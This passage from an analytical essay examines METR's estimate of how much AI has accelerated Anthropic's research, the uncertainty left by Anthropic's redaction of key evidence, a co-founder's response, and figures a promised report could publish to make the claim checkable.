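METR's central estimate of 1.9 is below 2, and METR credits AI with most of the acceleration, not all of it. The estimate also refers to a newer internal model, though Mowshowitz considers the two reasonably close. But at 2.8, the top of the confidence interval, AI would have doubled the pace by itself if it accounted for just 56 per cent of the increase. A rate averaged over a year also understates the current rate if AI's contribution has been growing. Anthropic's conclusion is compatible with METR's central estimate, but Mowshowitz is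 right that the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in that conclusion.

Outsiders can't check the most important step, attributing the speedup to AI. METR reports that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very uncertain. An obvious alternative explanation is that Anthropic hired people and bought chips for experiments faster than before.

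Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. He defended the redactions, saying that explaining what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and help others go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and where it stands relative to the threshold. His statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

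Such a report could make the claim much easier to check without describing any methods. For each model in the index, Anthropic could publish training compute as a multiple of the previous model's, so that outsiders could estimate the growth in algorithmic efficiency. It could also publish yearly growth rates for research staff, experimental compute and the compute that runs research agents, along with each one's share of spending. These figures would show how much of the increase in research effort came from ordinary expansion.
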